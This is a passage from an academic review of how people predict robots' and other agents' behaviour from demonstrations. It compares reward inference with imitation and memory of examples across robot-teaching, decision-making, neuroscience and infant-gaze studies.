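A demonstration is more informative to someone inferring rewards if fewer sets of reward weights would produce the same route. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested whether such demonstrations also teach people more. Fifty-four participants saw two or three demonstrations for each of three robots. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud, one chose between two goals with different rewards, and one could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each further move. One group of participants saw the most informative set of demonstrations, which the SCOT algorithm selected, and the others saw sets with medium or low information.

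People who saw the most informative sets gave the best route in 61% of the tests, compared with 65% for people who saw medium-information sets and 67% for low. The difference was not significant ($p=.30$), but with only 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People also tended to rate the most informative sets as the least informative.

Lee and colleagues chose less informative demonstrations that looked simple and differed from one another, because earlier studies had found that variety helps people learn. The experiment therefore compared informative demonstrations with simple, varied ones, and the informative ones had no advantage. This is roughly what we would expect if people predict by comparing new situations with remembered examples, although two or three demonstrations may have been too few for anyone to work out the reward weights.

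A second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per robot, tested *scaffolding*, in which a teacher starts with easy material and moves to harder material. One group saw demonstrations in order of increasing information, one saw them in the opposite order, and one saw only highly informative ones. Overall, the three groups did equally well ($p=.98$). In the hardest tests, the group that saw only highly informative demonstrations did better than the group that saw them in increasing order (46% against 34%, $p=.05$), but it did slightly worse in the other tests. Since hard tests resemble highly informative demonstrations, Lee and colleagues suggest that some people were imitating what they had seen.

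They also varied how the maps looked. Half of the participants saw uncluttered maps that changed little from one demonstration to the next, and the other half saw cluttered maps that changed a lot. The simpler, more uniform maps led to better answers in the hard tests (45% against 31%, $p<.001$) but made no difference in the others. Either strategy could explain this result. If adding one patch of mud turns a straight route into a detour, someone who infers rewards learns that mud lowers the robot's reward, and someone who compares cases learns to compare maps by their mud.

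Two coders sorted 47 optional comments by how the participants seemed to be learning. They classified 25 and 27 of them, respectively, as reward inference, 7 and 9 as imitation, and the rest as unclear. But the tutorial had explained that a route's score was a weighted sum of features, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged reward inference. The labels are also debatable. One participant who wrote that yellow tiles should be avoided, "but not always", was classified as an imitator, yet someone trying to work out the penalty for yellow tiles could have written the same thing.

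### Demonstrations that the viewer does not expect

How much a demonstration teaches also depends on what the viewer already believes. In 2022, Lee and colleagues began to select demonstrations by comparing the robot's route with the route the viewer would have predicted. When the two differ, the true weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w^\top\bigl(\mu_{\text{shown}}-\mu_{\text{expected}}\bigr)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ adds up the features along a route. For example, a viewer who expects a 4-step detour but sees the robot cross the mud learns that the mud penalty is at most 4.

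Standard IRL algorithms compare the robot's route with alternatives that change one move and then follow the best policy from there. Lee and colleagues argue that people rarely think of these routes, some of which make no sense under any reward, such as avoiding one patch of mud and then walking through the next. Their algorithm samples candidate reward weights from a model of the viewer's beliefs and works out the route each candidate would produce on every available map. Like Huang and colleagues' algorithm, it then picks demonstrations one at a time, but it chooses the one that shrinks the range of remaining candidates the most.

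By the same reasoning, a test should be easy if most of the candidates the viewer still considers possible lead to the right answer. Suppose the robot's true mud penalty is 3, and a viewer who has seen the 2-step detour thinks every penalty from 2 to 20 is equally likely.

| Extra steps in the detour | What the robot does | Share of candidates that predict this | Factor by which seeing it narrows the range |
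|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detour | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | crosses the mud | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| 10 | crosses the mud | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 16 | crosses the mud | 0.78 | 1.3 |

The map with the 4-step detour is both the best next demonstration and the hardest test of the four, because only one in nine of the viewer's candidates predicts the crossing.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on 216 people and excluded 4 of them. The participants saw five to seven demonstrations each of the delivery robot, the skateboard robot and a robot that paid different penalties for two kinds of tile. The algorithm used the viewer's expected routes for half of the participants and one-move changes for the other half. Within each half, one group learned about the features gradually, for example mud and steps first, then recharging and steps, then all three. The table gives the percentage of tests in which people found the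 best route.

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-move changes | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-move changes | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expected routes | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expected routes | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Neither change significantly affected overall accuracy. Using the viewer's expected routes raised accuracy in hard tests (44% against 37% on average, $p=.048$) but lowered it in easy ones (83% against 90%, $p=.002$). The drop in easy tests came entirely from the group that had to learn about all the features at once. All four sets of demonstrations narrowed the weights to the same final range, so an ideal learner would have done equally well with any of them. The differences must come from how easily people could follow the demonstrations.

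The estimate of difficulty worked better than the selection method. People found the best route in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. A 2021 estimate that ignored the viewer's beliefs had separated the tests by difficulty about as well (89%, 68% and 36%), though the robots and tests were not all the same. These figures are only weak evidence of reward inference. Routes that few sets of weights produce may also be longer or less obvious, which would make them hard to predict by any method. Neither study had a group that saw no demonstrations, so we don't know how many of the easy tests people could have solved just by looking for a short route.

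### Tests and corrections during the lesson

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests to the lesson. Their program keeps a set of candidate weights that the viewer might believe. After each demonstration or wrong answer, it lowers the probability of candidates that conflict with the new evidence, with larger reductions for greater conflict. It then picks demonstrations and tests to correct the viewer's apparent mistake.

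The analysis covered 204 people in three groups. The first saw only demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw the correct route after a mistake. The third had the full lesson, in which a mistake led to extra demonstrations and more tests until the person got one right. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group.

Lee and colleagues scored the final tests by *regret*, the reward a person's route loses compared with the best route. Average regret was 0.42 after demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 after the full lesson. The full lesson was significantly better than demonstrations alone ($p=.027$), mostly because of the harder skateboard task, where it reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33.

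Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), gives two reasons for caution about this result. He first scored each answer as right or wrong, as in the earlier studies, and found no significant differences. Doubling the p-value to account for the two scoring methods raises it to about .054. He also ran the full-lesson group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups, so he could not have assigned people to all three groups at random.

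Lee also asked participants to guess the weights. He checked only whether they had the right signs, which show whether the robot seeks or avoids each feature. Just 218 of 402 sets of guesses (54%) passed. Lee takes this to suggest that people don't use anything like the IRL algorithm. But some participants may have entered penalties as positive numbers, and others may have had a sense of the robot's trade-offs that they couldn't express as weights.

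### Unexpected examples are usually varied examples

Demonstrations chosen for reward inference can also help someone who only compares cases. In the mud example, a viewer who has seen only detours learns most about the penalty from a crossing, which is also the kind of case missing from that viewer's memory. Huang and colleagues had to add coverage to their teaching sequences, but an algorithm that looks for unexpected behaviour will often provide coverage without having it as a separate goal.

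None of the three studies by Lee and his colleagues included a group that saw the same number of demonstrations chosen purely for variety, or tested whether an exemplar model could have predicted the answers. The closest comparison is the 2021 experiment, in which varied, less informative sets taught people at least as well as the most informative ones. The full lesson in 2024 also leaves open whether people relied on remembered examples. The program chose tests that looked unlike the demonstrations and showed people the correct route when they failed, so each mistake gave them another unfamiliar case to remember.

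A better control would give every group the same examples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which everyone gets the same demonstrations and test maps and only the test format differs, so more varied examples can't explain a difference between groups. But this design can't show whether choosing examples for reward inference helps, because nobody sees examples chosen in another way.

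These successes therefore show that a model of reward inference can help a teacher find useful examples, at least for difficult predictions. But people may have learned from those examples without inferring a reward.

### Turns and forced crossings

Variety among examples matters less when people see only one demonstration before each prediction. Li, Scalise and colleagues, in *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories* (2017), showed 90 people a robot's route across a park of grass and rock, then asked them to draw its route across a new park. Each person did this for 16 maps. On six of the maps, the robot preferred one terrain, losing 1 point for each tile of it and 10 for each tile of the other.

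Li and colleagues varied two features of the demonstrated routes. An *inflection point* is a place where the robot turns. A *compromise point* is a place where the robot steps onto higher-cost terrain although a lower-cost tile is within reach, because going around would increase the route's total cost. They scored each drawn route by dividing the cost of the best route by the cost of the drawn one, so a score of 0.5 means the drawn route had twice the cost of the best route.

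| Turns in the demonstration | Average score with no compromise points | Average score with four compromise points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

When the robot turns away from rock, its preference for grass is easy to see. At compromise points, it crosses rock because no way around would have earned more reward. An ideal observer can work this out, so these points should not confuse it. But people predicted worse after seeing them, even when the same route also included turns. They may have judged the robot's preference by how much of each terrain it crossed, or simply expected it to cross rock again. They may also have tried to infer a reward without noticing how much the detour would have reduced it.

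People were more confident after seeing compromise points, although their predictions were worse. Li and colleagues suggest that someone who has never seen the robot cross rock may be unsure what it will do when it has to. This resembles Huang's explanation for coverage, except that here seeing the missing behaviour raised confidence but not accuracy.

On the other ten maps, the robot had no preference and its turns were arbitrary. The average score fell from 0.99 for straight routes across an even mix of terrain to 0.83 for some routes with four turns, so people drew detours the robot had no reason to take. They did slightly worse when the turns led from one terrain to the other than when the turns stayed on the same terrain ($p=.001$). Someone who only copied the shape of the route would do equally well in both cases, so at least some people seem to have inferred a terrain preference from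 the turns.

Everyone saw the same map for each combination of turns and compromise points, in the same order, so quirks of individual maps could explain some of these differences.

### Telling people the reward

A robot's designers could tell people the reward weights instead of showing them demonstrations. Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that people would find it hard to work out the robot's behaviour from these numbers. They cited an experiment in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), which they took to suggest that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward.

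The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues did not make that comparison. Each participant received a list of prices for a robot's travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Participants then saw a map of the robot's planned route, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusions, and judged whether it was the best route at those prices. A control group of 49 people saw only this information. Another 50 also saw up to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what the robot would gain and lose by taking each.

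The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). In the fitted model, this raises a typical person's accuracy from about 68% to 89% when the robot's route was the best one, and from about 44% to 75% when a better one existed. Everyone saw both the prices and a route, and nobody had to predict a new route. The prices also represented the participant's own preferences, which the robot shared in only half of the cases. The result still supports the narrower point that people find it hard to plan from known weights. Without the alternatives, people with a map and every price missed a better route more often than not.

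*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) suggests that stating a reward's weights may work well when it has a few interpretable features, while demonstrations may be better for rewards that are hard to interpret. Sanneman and Shah later compared the two methods in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). According to Lee, people in both of their tasks did best when they knew the weights. However, the demonstrations came from Highlights, which shows states where the best action is much better than the worst. Highlights doesn't choose examples for reward inference, so demonstrations chosen for that purpose might have worked as well as stating the weights.

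Lee designed a comparison between his full lesson and stating the reward weights outright. One group got only the weights, as numbers and a bar chart, one got only the lesson, and one got both. The weights stayed on the screen during the tests so that nobody had to remember them. He expected the group with both to do best, followed by the lesson-only group and then the weights-only group. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) return to these two methods in the journal article *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

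This design can help separate inferring the weights from planning with them. People who get only the weights have no remembered routes to copy, so if they predict well, they must be planning from the reward. Sanneman and Shah's result suggests that people can do this in simple tasks, but it doesn't show that they infer a reward when they see only demonstrations.

### Goals that the reward does not contain

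Telling people the reward might also stop them from assuming the agent has other goals. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked nine people to think aloud while they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake. One thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. An observer who believes this might expect the agent to stay far from holes even when a shorter route would work just as well.

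People also described the agent's goals (23 of 264 statements), what it knew (36) and how it made decisions (50). Some of the statements about decisions only described a pattern of moves, such as one down and one right, then two down and one right. Someone could continue such a pattern without knowing what the agent wanted.

Hilpert and colleagues may have influenced these answers by asking what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it was acting as it did. In a follow-up with 34 people and two simulated service robots, they described the reward beforehand and asked directly about the robot's goals. We therefore can't tell from the answers how often people think about goals unprompted. They also didn't ask participants to predict what the robots would do in a new situation, so we don't know whether people who mention a goal would use it to predict behaviour.

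## Copying choices or inferring preferences

Psychologists and neuroscientists have also compared the two strategies using agents that only choose between a few options, such as bags of sweets or slot machines. Having few options makes it easier to design a test in which copying a choice and inferring the reason for it lead to different answers. The results suggest that people do more than copy. But copying is cruder than comparing a new situation with remembered ones, so these experiments are a weaker test of exemplar models than they may seem.

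### What a choice reveals about a preference

In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) asked 43 students to sort 47 cards by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet, $x$. Each card showed the person's choice among up to five bags of sweets. The chosen bag always contained $x$, and sometimes other sweets too.

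*Inverse decision-making* is reward inference from choices like these. The observer assumes that the value of a bag is the sum of the values $u_i$ of the sweets in it, and that people tend to choose the bag they value most:

$$P(\text{bag } j\mid u)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},\qquad U_j=\sum_{i\in j}u_i.$$

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the value of $x$ from the choice. Economists use the same model to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases.

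On the rival account, observers infer the preference directly from visible features of the choice, without this reasoning. For example, an observer might think that someone likes $x$ more if they chose a bag with few other sweets in it, or turned down many other bags. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and combined them in two models. One uses a weighted sum of the features, and the other sorts the cards by the most important feature and uses the rest to break ties.

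Two of the cards show how the accounts differ. On both, the person chooses a bag containing $a$ and $x$ and rejects three others. On the first card, the rejected bags contain $b$ and $x$, $c$ and $x$, and $d$ and $x$. On the second, they contain only $b$, only $c$ and only $d$. A rule that counts the sweets in the chosen bag and the number of rejected bags treats the two cards as equally strong evidence.

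Under inverse decision-making, the first card provides no evidence about $x$, because the person would have got $x$ from any bag. For the second card, suppose every other sweet has a value of 1 and the value of $x$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The probability of the observed choice is $e/(e+3)$, or 0.48, if $x$ is worth 1, and $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 0.87, if it is worth 3. The choice therefore raises the probability of the higher value from 0.50 to 0.65. The students also judged the second card to be stronger evidence, ranking it 23rd from the bottom on average, compared with seventh for the first card.

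The feature-based account can also separate these cards, but it needs a third feature, whether $x$ is in every bag. Other pairs of cards need other features. For most students, both feature-based models needed at least four features to match the accuracy of inverse decision-making. For 14 of the 41 students in the analysis, the weighted model could not match it even with all ten features. This is fairly strong evidence against the feature-based account, because Jern and colleagues fitted the weighted model's weights to the rankings but fixed the inverse model's settings in advance.

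The inverse model's predicted ranks differed from the students' average ranks by only 2.3 places out of 47, compared with roughly 15 for a random order. A simpler model, which ranks each choice by how surprising it is, had an average error of 7.0 places. It goes wrong on the first card above. Someone picking at random would choose that bag only a quarter of the time, so the choice is surprising, but it gives no information about $x$.

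In a second experiment, the bags contained electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of sweets, and 42 other students judged how tolerable the person found shock $x$. Choosing one sweet over four others suggests a strong liking for it, but choosing one shock over four others is weaker evidence of tolerance, because almost anyone would do so. The inverse model accounts for this by assuming that the values are mostly negative.

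The students agreed less with each other about shocks. Of the 39 in the analysis, 20 fell into two groups whose average rankings fitted one of two versions of inverse decision-making best. Another nine fell into two groups that a model with two features fitted better. The other ten didn't belong to any group. Jern and colleagues conclude that the feature-based approach is psychologically implausible, but it fitted the rankings of nine students best, so it is hard to accept that the approach is implausible for everyone.

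These experiments test only the first half of reward inference, working out a preference from a choice. The students didn't have to predict what the person would choose next, and they had no earlier choices by the same person to compare. Someone who can infer a preference when asked might still predict the next choice by recalling a similar one.

### Watching an agent with different tastes

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), participants faced the reverse problem, in which they already knew what the agent liked and had to work out what each option would deliver.

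Forty-three people ranked ten foods, then each watched two agents, one with tastes similar to their own and one with very different tastes. The agents were computer programs, but participants thought they were watching other people by video. Participants learned each agent's tastes beforehand, and all of them could rank the foods as the agent would.

The agent then played three slot machines, which delivered the same three foods with different hidden probabilities. On each trial, the agent chose between two of the machines, and participants saw the choice but never the food. On a third of the trials, participants made their own choice between two machines, knowing they would have to eat a food from one of these choices at the end.

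Copying and inference lead to the same choice when the agent and the participant have the same tastes. Suppose the agent likes nuts best, then crisps, then olives, and keeps choosing machine A. A participant who also likes nuts best should choose A under either strategy. If the participant prefers olives, copying will get them the wrong food, but they can infer that A probably delivers a lot of nuts and choose a different machine.

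In the imitation model, every machine starts with a value of 0.5. Each time the agent chooses machine A, its value moves towards 1 at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$V_A\leftarrow V_A+\eta\,(1-V_A).$$

Simple copying would obviously fail with an agent who has opposite tastes, so Collette and colleagues let participants reverse the values before making their own choice:

$$V_A^{\text{self}}=(1-\theta)\,V_A+\theta\,(1-V_A).$$

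At $\theta=0$ the participant copies the agent, and at $\theta=1$ they do the opposite.

In the inference model, the participant keeps an estimate $p_A(i)$ of the probability that machine A delivers food $i$, where food 1 is the agent's favourite and food 3 the one it likes least. Collette and colleagues found full Bayesian inference impractical to compute here, because it would have to consider every possible sequence of foods the agent might have received. They used a simpler rule. When the agent chooses machine A over machine B, the participant multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers:

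$$p_A(i)\leftarrow\frac{\epsilon_i\,p_A(i)}{\sum_j\epsilon_j\,p_A(j)},\qquad p_B(i)\leftarrow\frac{\epsilon_{4-i}\,p_B(i)}{\sum_j\epsilon_{4-j}\,p_B(j)}.$$

The multipliers are in reverse order for the rejected machine. The printed rule leaves out the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the multipliers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the participant initially thinks that each machine delivers each food a third of the time. After seeing the agent choose A, they estimate that A delivers nuts, crisps and olives with probabilities 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and that B delivers them with probabilities 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. If the participant values olives at 3, crisps at 2 and nuts at 1, then A is worth 1.67 on average and B is worth 2.33, so they should choose B, whereas they should choose A if they shared the agent's tastes.

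Participants chose their own best machine about as often with either agent, but with the dissimilar agent they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often. Copying in reverse should produce about as many extra mistakes with the best machine as with the worst, and leave the frequency of middle choices unchanged. The inference model fitted almost every participant's choices better than the imitation model did. It also fitted the choices better than a model in which participants learn how the agent ranks the machines without considering what the machines deliver.

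### Objections to the slot-machine study

In comments that the journal *eLife* published with the article, the reviewers asked why the models should differ over the middle machine in particular. Collette and colleagues replied that people vary most in how much they like the food in the middle of their ranking. One person may like it almost as much as their favourite, while another may hardly want it. Reversing the agent's choices swaps the best and worst machines but leaves the middle one in the middle, so the imitation model can't describe these differences.

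This reply suggests another explanation for the better fit. Collette and colleagues estimated the multipliers $\epsilon_i$ from each participant's own choices, and acknowledge that these multipliers can capture a person's tastes as well as how the person learns. The inference model may have fit better partly because it could adjust to how much each participant liked the middle food. The researchers could have checked this by asking participants how much they liked each food and fixing these values before fitting either model.

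The basic imitation model also has the handicap that it never lowers a machine's value when the agent rejects it, so values only go up. At a learning rate of 0.2, a machine the agent has chosen 10 times has a value of 0.95, and one chosen 20 times has a value of 0.99. After many trials, such machines have nearly the same value unless the learning rate is very low. A second imitation model avoids this by lowering the value of the rejected machine, but inference beat that model too.

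The reviewers also questioned the use of a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Participants did worse overall with the dissimilar agent ($p=.04$), but a two-tailed test would give about .08. Collette and colleagues replied that they had good reason to expect worse performance, since learning from someone with different tastes should be harder. The comparison between the models doesn't depend on this test.

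Reviewers also thought that the researchers had searched participants' brain scans, taken during the task, for effects in regions that were too small and possibly arbitrary, so the researchers switched to a stricter test across the whole brain. In one region near the front, activity followed how valuable the chosen machine was to the agent, even when the participant had very different tastes. This suggests that people kept track of what the agent wanted while they watched it.

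The experiment doesn't show how participants would have predicted the agent's next choice, because nobody asked them to. There were only three possible pairs of machines, so they could have predicted well by remembering what the agent usually chose from each pair. They needed to think about the foods only to make a good choice for themselves.

A test that asked participants to choose between machines they had never seen together would make copying harder. Collette and colleagues point out that someone who has inferred what the machines deliver can also make these choices. Suppose a participant watches one agent play machines A, B and C, and another play D, E and F, and then has to choose between A and D. Copying won't help much, because the agents' choices show only how each machine compares with others in the same set.

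### Switching between imitation and emulation

A later experiment by members of the same laboratory changed which machines were available from one trial to the next. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, ask how people decide between two strategies. *Choice imitation* means repeating the agent's recent choices. *Goal emulation* means inferring what the agent is after and choosing accordingly, so it is a form of reward inference. (The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* uses "emulation" differently, for learning from the rewards that other people receive.)

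In this task, three slot machines deliver green, blue or red tokens, and one of the machines is unavailable on each trial. Only one colour is worth anything at a given time, and it changes without warning. The agent knows which colour is valuable and always picks the best available machine. Participants see the proportions of colours on each machine but don't know which colour is valuable. They watch the agent on two-thirds of the trials and play on the rest.

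Suppose the machines deliver tokens with these probabilities.

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On the first trial, machine 3 is unavailable and the agent picks machine 1 over machine 2. If blue or red were valuable, it would have picked machine 2, so the valuable colour must be green. On the next trial, machine 1 is unavailable and the agent picks machine 3 over machine 2, which also fits green being valuable. The participant then chooses between machines 1 and 3. Someone who copies the agent's last choice will pick machine 3, but someone who has inferred its goal will pick machine 1.

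This is a transfer test like the ones with robots on new maps. It is closer to a prediction task than the food experiment because the same colour is valuable to both the participant and the agent, so the participant's best choice is the one the agent would make.

Charpentier and colleagues propose that people give more weight to whichever strategy currently seems more reliable, which they call *arbitration*. If $\omega$ is the probability of using emulation on a given trial, the probability of choosing machine $a$ is

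$$P(a)=\omega\,P_{\text{emulation}}(a)+(1-\omega)\,P_{\text{imitation}}(a).$$

Emulation is reliable when the observer can tell what the agent wants, and imitation is reliable when the agent's choices have been consistent. One simple rule for setting the weight is

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_{\text{emulation}}-R_{\text{imitation}}+\delta)}},$$

where each $R$ is the reliability of a strategy and $\delta$ is the person's general leaning towards emulation. Suppose $\delta$ is 0, and emulation gives machine 1 a probability of 0.9 while imitation gives it 0.2. With reliabilities of 0.8 for emulation and 0.3 for imitation, $\omega$ is 0.62 and the person picks machine 1 with a probability of 0.64. If the reliabilities are the other way round, this falls to 0.46. Huang's combined model, by contrast, takes the smaller of the two scores no matter how reliable each strategy is.

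Charpentier and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. They registered their models and analyses before collecting data for the second study, which tested the models on new people. To test each model, they fitted it to the choices of 24 people and used it to predict those of the other six, repeating this until they had predicted everyone's choices. Guessing at random between the two available machines would be right half the time.

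| Model | Correct predictions, first study | Correct predictions, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Arbitration | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Arbitration, copying only the agent's last choice | 76.5% | 76.2% |

The models in the first three rows were in the registered plan, and each figure is for the better of two versions. The researchers added the last model afterwards. In this model, the weight depends only on how reliable emulation is, and people copy the agent's last choice when they aren't sure what it wants. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, published in 2020, is the final article.

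### Whether the balance really shifts

The valuable colour changed once in stable blocks of 30 trials. In volatile blocks it changed five times, which made the agent's past choices a poorer guide. Blocks also differed in how often each machine delivered its main colour. In some it was 75% of the time, so it was easy to see which machine was best for a given colour, and in others it was only half the time.

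In the fitted arbitration model, the average weight on emulation was highest in volatile blocks with clear colours (0.60 in the first study and 0.55 in the second) and lowest in stable blocks with less clear colours (0.47 and 0.43). But this weight depends on reliability, which these conditions affect, so the shift is partly built into the model.

Charpentier and colleagues also checked how well each strategy alone fitted participants' choices. Emulation fitted better when the colours were clear, and imitation fitted better when they were less clear and the agent's choices were stable. When the colours were less clear and the valuable colour changed often, the two fitted about equally well.

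A person who never changed their mix of strategies could produce much the same pattern. Suppose someone uses emulation on a random half of the trials and imitation on the rest. On one trial, imitation gives machine 1 a probability of 0.2, while emulation gives it 0.9 if the colours are clear and 0.65 if they are less clear. With clear colours, this person picks machine 1 with a probability of 0.55. The average probability that each model gives to the person's actual choice is then 0.54 for emulation and 0.47 for imitation. With less clear colours, the averages are 0.48 for emulation and 0.55 for imitation. The better-fitting model changes from emulation to imitation, with a gap of about 0.07 each time, even though the mix stays the same. The gaps in the study were about 0.05.

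None of the nine registered models mixed copying and inference in fixed proportions, so beating them doesn't establish that people shift the balance from trial to trial. The evidence that people use both strategies is stronger. In both studies, the agent's past choices and the inferred value of the colours together predicted people's choices better than either did alone.

The emulation weight also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29, about twice the difference between the two extreme conditions. A person's usual way of learning from others may therefore matter more than how volatile or unclear the task is, at least over the range that Charpentier and colleagues tested.

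### Comparing situations instead of copying

The imitation models in these studies record which machines the agent chose, but not which alternatives it had. An exemplar model also uses the alternatives. In the example with the three coloured machines, its prediction depends on how the observer compares the trials.

| How the observer predicts | Prediction for machines 1 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last choice | Machine 3 |
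| Compares which machine is unavailable | Either, with equal probability |
| Compares the amount of green | Machine 1 |
| Compares the amount of blue | Machine 3 |
| Infers the valuable colour | Machine 1 |

The agent chose the greener machine on both earlier trials, so an observer who remembers this will expect it to do so again. This observer can make the same prediction as someone who has inferred the agent's goal without working out that green is valuable. An observer who instead noticed that the agent chose the machine with less blue each time will make the wrong prediction.

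Neither Collette and colleagues nor Charpentier and colleagues tested a model like this. Their results are evidence against the idea that people only copy past choices or reverse them, but don't rule out that people compare situations and pay attention to the right features. An experimenter could test this by fitting an exemplar model to the same choices, using each person's own judgements of which trials are similar.

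### Inferring plans for building with blocks

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) studies a richer kind of choice, in which a person rearranges a small stack of blocks. In one experiment, 60 participants saw the builder's first move and judged which of two arrangements the builder was aiming for. They also saw pairs of starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first moves the builder had made.

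The researchers' model, GenEA, plans the whole sequence of hand movements. It simulates gravity, so it can find plans in which removing one block lets the blocks above it fall into place. For a given goal, the probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-\kappa C}$, where $C$ is the energy of the movements and a higher $\kappa$ gives more weight to efficient plans. To infer the goal, the model takes the most probable plan for each goal that starts with the observed move and compares their probabilities. If these are 0.6 for one goal and 0.2 for the other, the model's preference for the first goal is $0.6/0.8$, or 0.75.

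The model's preferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.88. In a second experiment, 60 people judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. The model also partly predicted how long people took to answer. They tended to be slower when the two options were more evenly matched under the model. In a third experiment, 60 people rated how hard it would be for someone to cross a series of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91.

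GenEA fitted people's judgements better than all the alternatives in the three experiments. One alternative was the same planner without the simulation of gravity and of how objects push on each other. Others were simple rules, such as choosing the goal that leaves the blocks the shortest distance to travel, assuming two hands whenever more than one block has moved, or judging the difficulty of platforms by how easily they topple. The last was OpenAI's GPT-5, and its result can't show how well newer models would do.

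None of these alternatives predicts by comparing the builder's behaviour with remembered examples. The distance rule comes closest, but it compares the current arrangement with a possible final one, not with earlier cases. Participants had no record of what the same builder had done before. They would have had to use examples of other people they had seen moving things.

Shah and colleagues' results show that people can take account of an agent's body and the physics of its surroundings when they infer what it is doing. A small change to the experiment could test whether they also do this when they have an example to copy. Participants could first watch the builder move two blocks with one hand while holding a cup in the other, and then predict how the builder will move them with both hands free. Participants who expect the builder to repeat the same action should predict one hand, while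 those who consider why the builder used only one hand should predict two whenever that takes less effort.

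## Predicting an agent's path after an obstacle is removed

Developmental psychologists began running transfer tests on infants in the 1990s. They show infants an agent taking a detour around an obstacle, and then they remove the obstacle. Later experiments use other changes that also distinguish comparison with remembered examples from inference of the agent's objective.

| Change after the examples | Same movement as before | Movement that serves the apparent goal |
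|---|---|---|
| A barrier in front of the target disappears | Jump | Straight path |
| Two objects swap places | Reach to the old place | Reach to the old object |
| A blocked short path opens | Long path | Short path |
| The usual path breaks | Usual path | Other path |

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers infer it from their gaze. Some measure how long infants look at an event after it has happened, and others measure where they look just before it. The two measures often give opposite results.

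### A jump over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle and touched a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then took the rectangle away. The small circle now either jumped as before or went straight to the large one. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump. In later work, which Csibra and Gergely (1998) summarise in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, 9-month-olds also looked longer at the jump.

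Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The infants looked longer when the circle repeated the movement they had already seen many times than when it took the straight path, which they had never seen it take. This suggests that they had not expected the circle to repeat its movement.

A control group that Premack and Premack (1997) describe in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* makes it unlikely that infants looked longer at the jump just because it was more fun to watch than a straight line. The control infants first saw the same jump with no barrier between the circles, and later looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. If jumps were more interesting, both groups should have looked longer at them. Repetition alone doesn't explain the control group's result either, because these infants had also seen only jumps and yet did not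 look longer at the straight path. On Gergely and colleagues' account, a circle that jumps when there is no barrier isn't taking a sensible route, so the infants had no basis for predicting how it would move next.

Csibra and Gergely explain the results with a *principle of rational action*, under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach the goal in the circumstances. Baker and colleagues later turned this idea into their inverse-planning model. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants use their own view of the scene, which works until an agent acts on a false belief. They don't assume that infants think the circle wants anything or knows about the barrier, but they acknowledge that their results can't rule out that infants attribute desires to it.

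Premack and Premack accept that infants attribute a goal to the circle but deny that they judge whether it acts rationally. They think infants expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when conditions change, as a matter of ordinary motor competence. This dispute matters less for the question of how observers predict, because on both accounts the infant uses a goal to predict a movement the agent has never made.

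They also raise the question of whether infants would still think the circle was trying to reach the other circle if it jumped higher than it needed to, or did two flips on the way over. Neither account answers this question, which is like asking how far a drive can be from the best one before a viewer in Huang and colleagues' models rejects an objective.

### Memories from outside the laboratory

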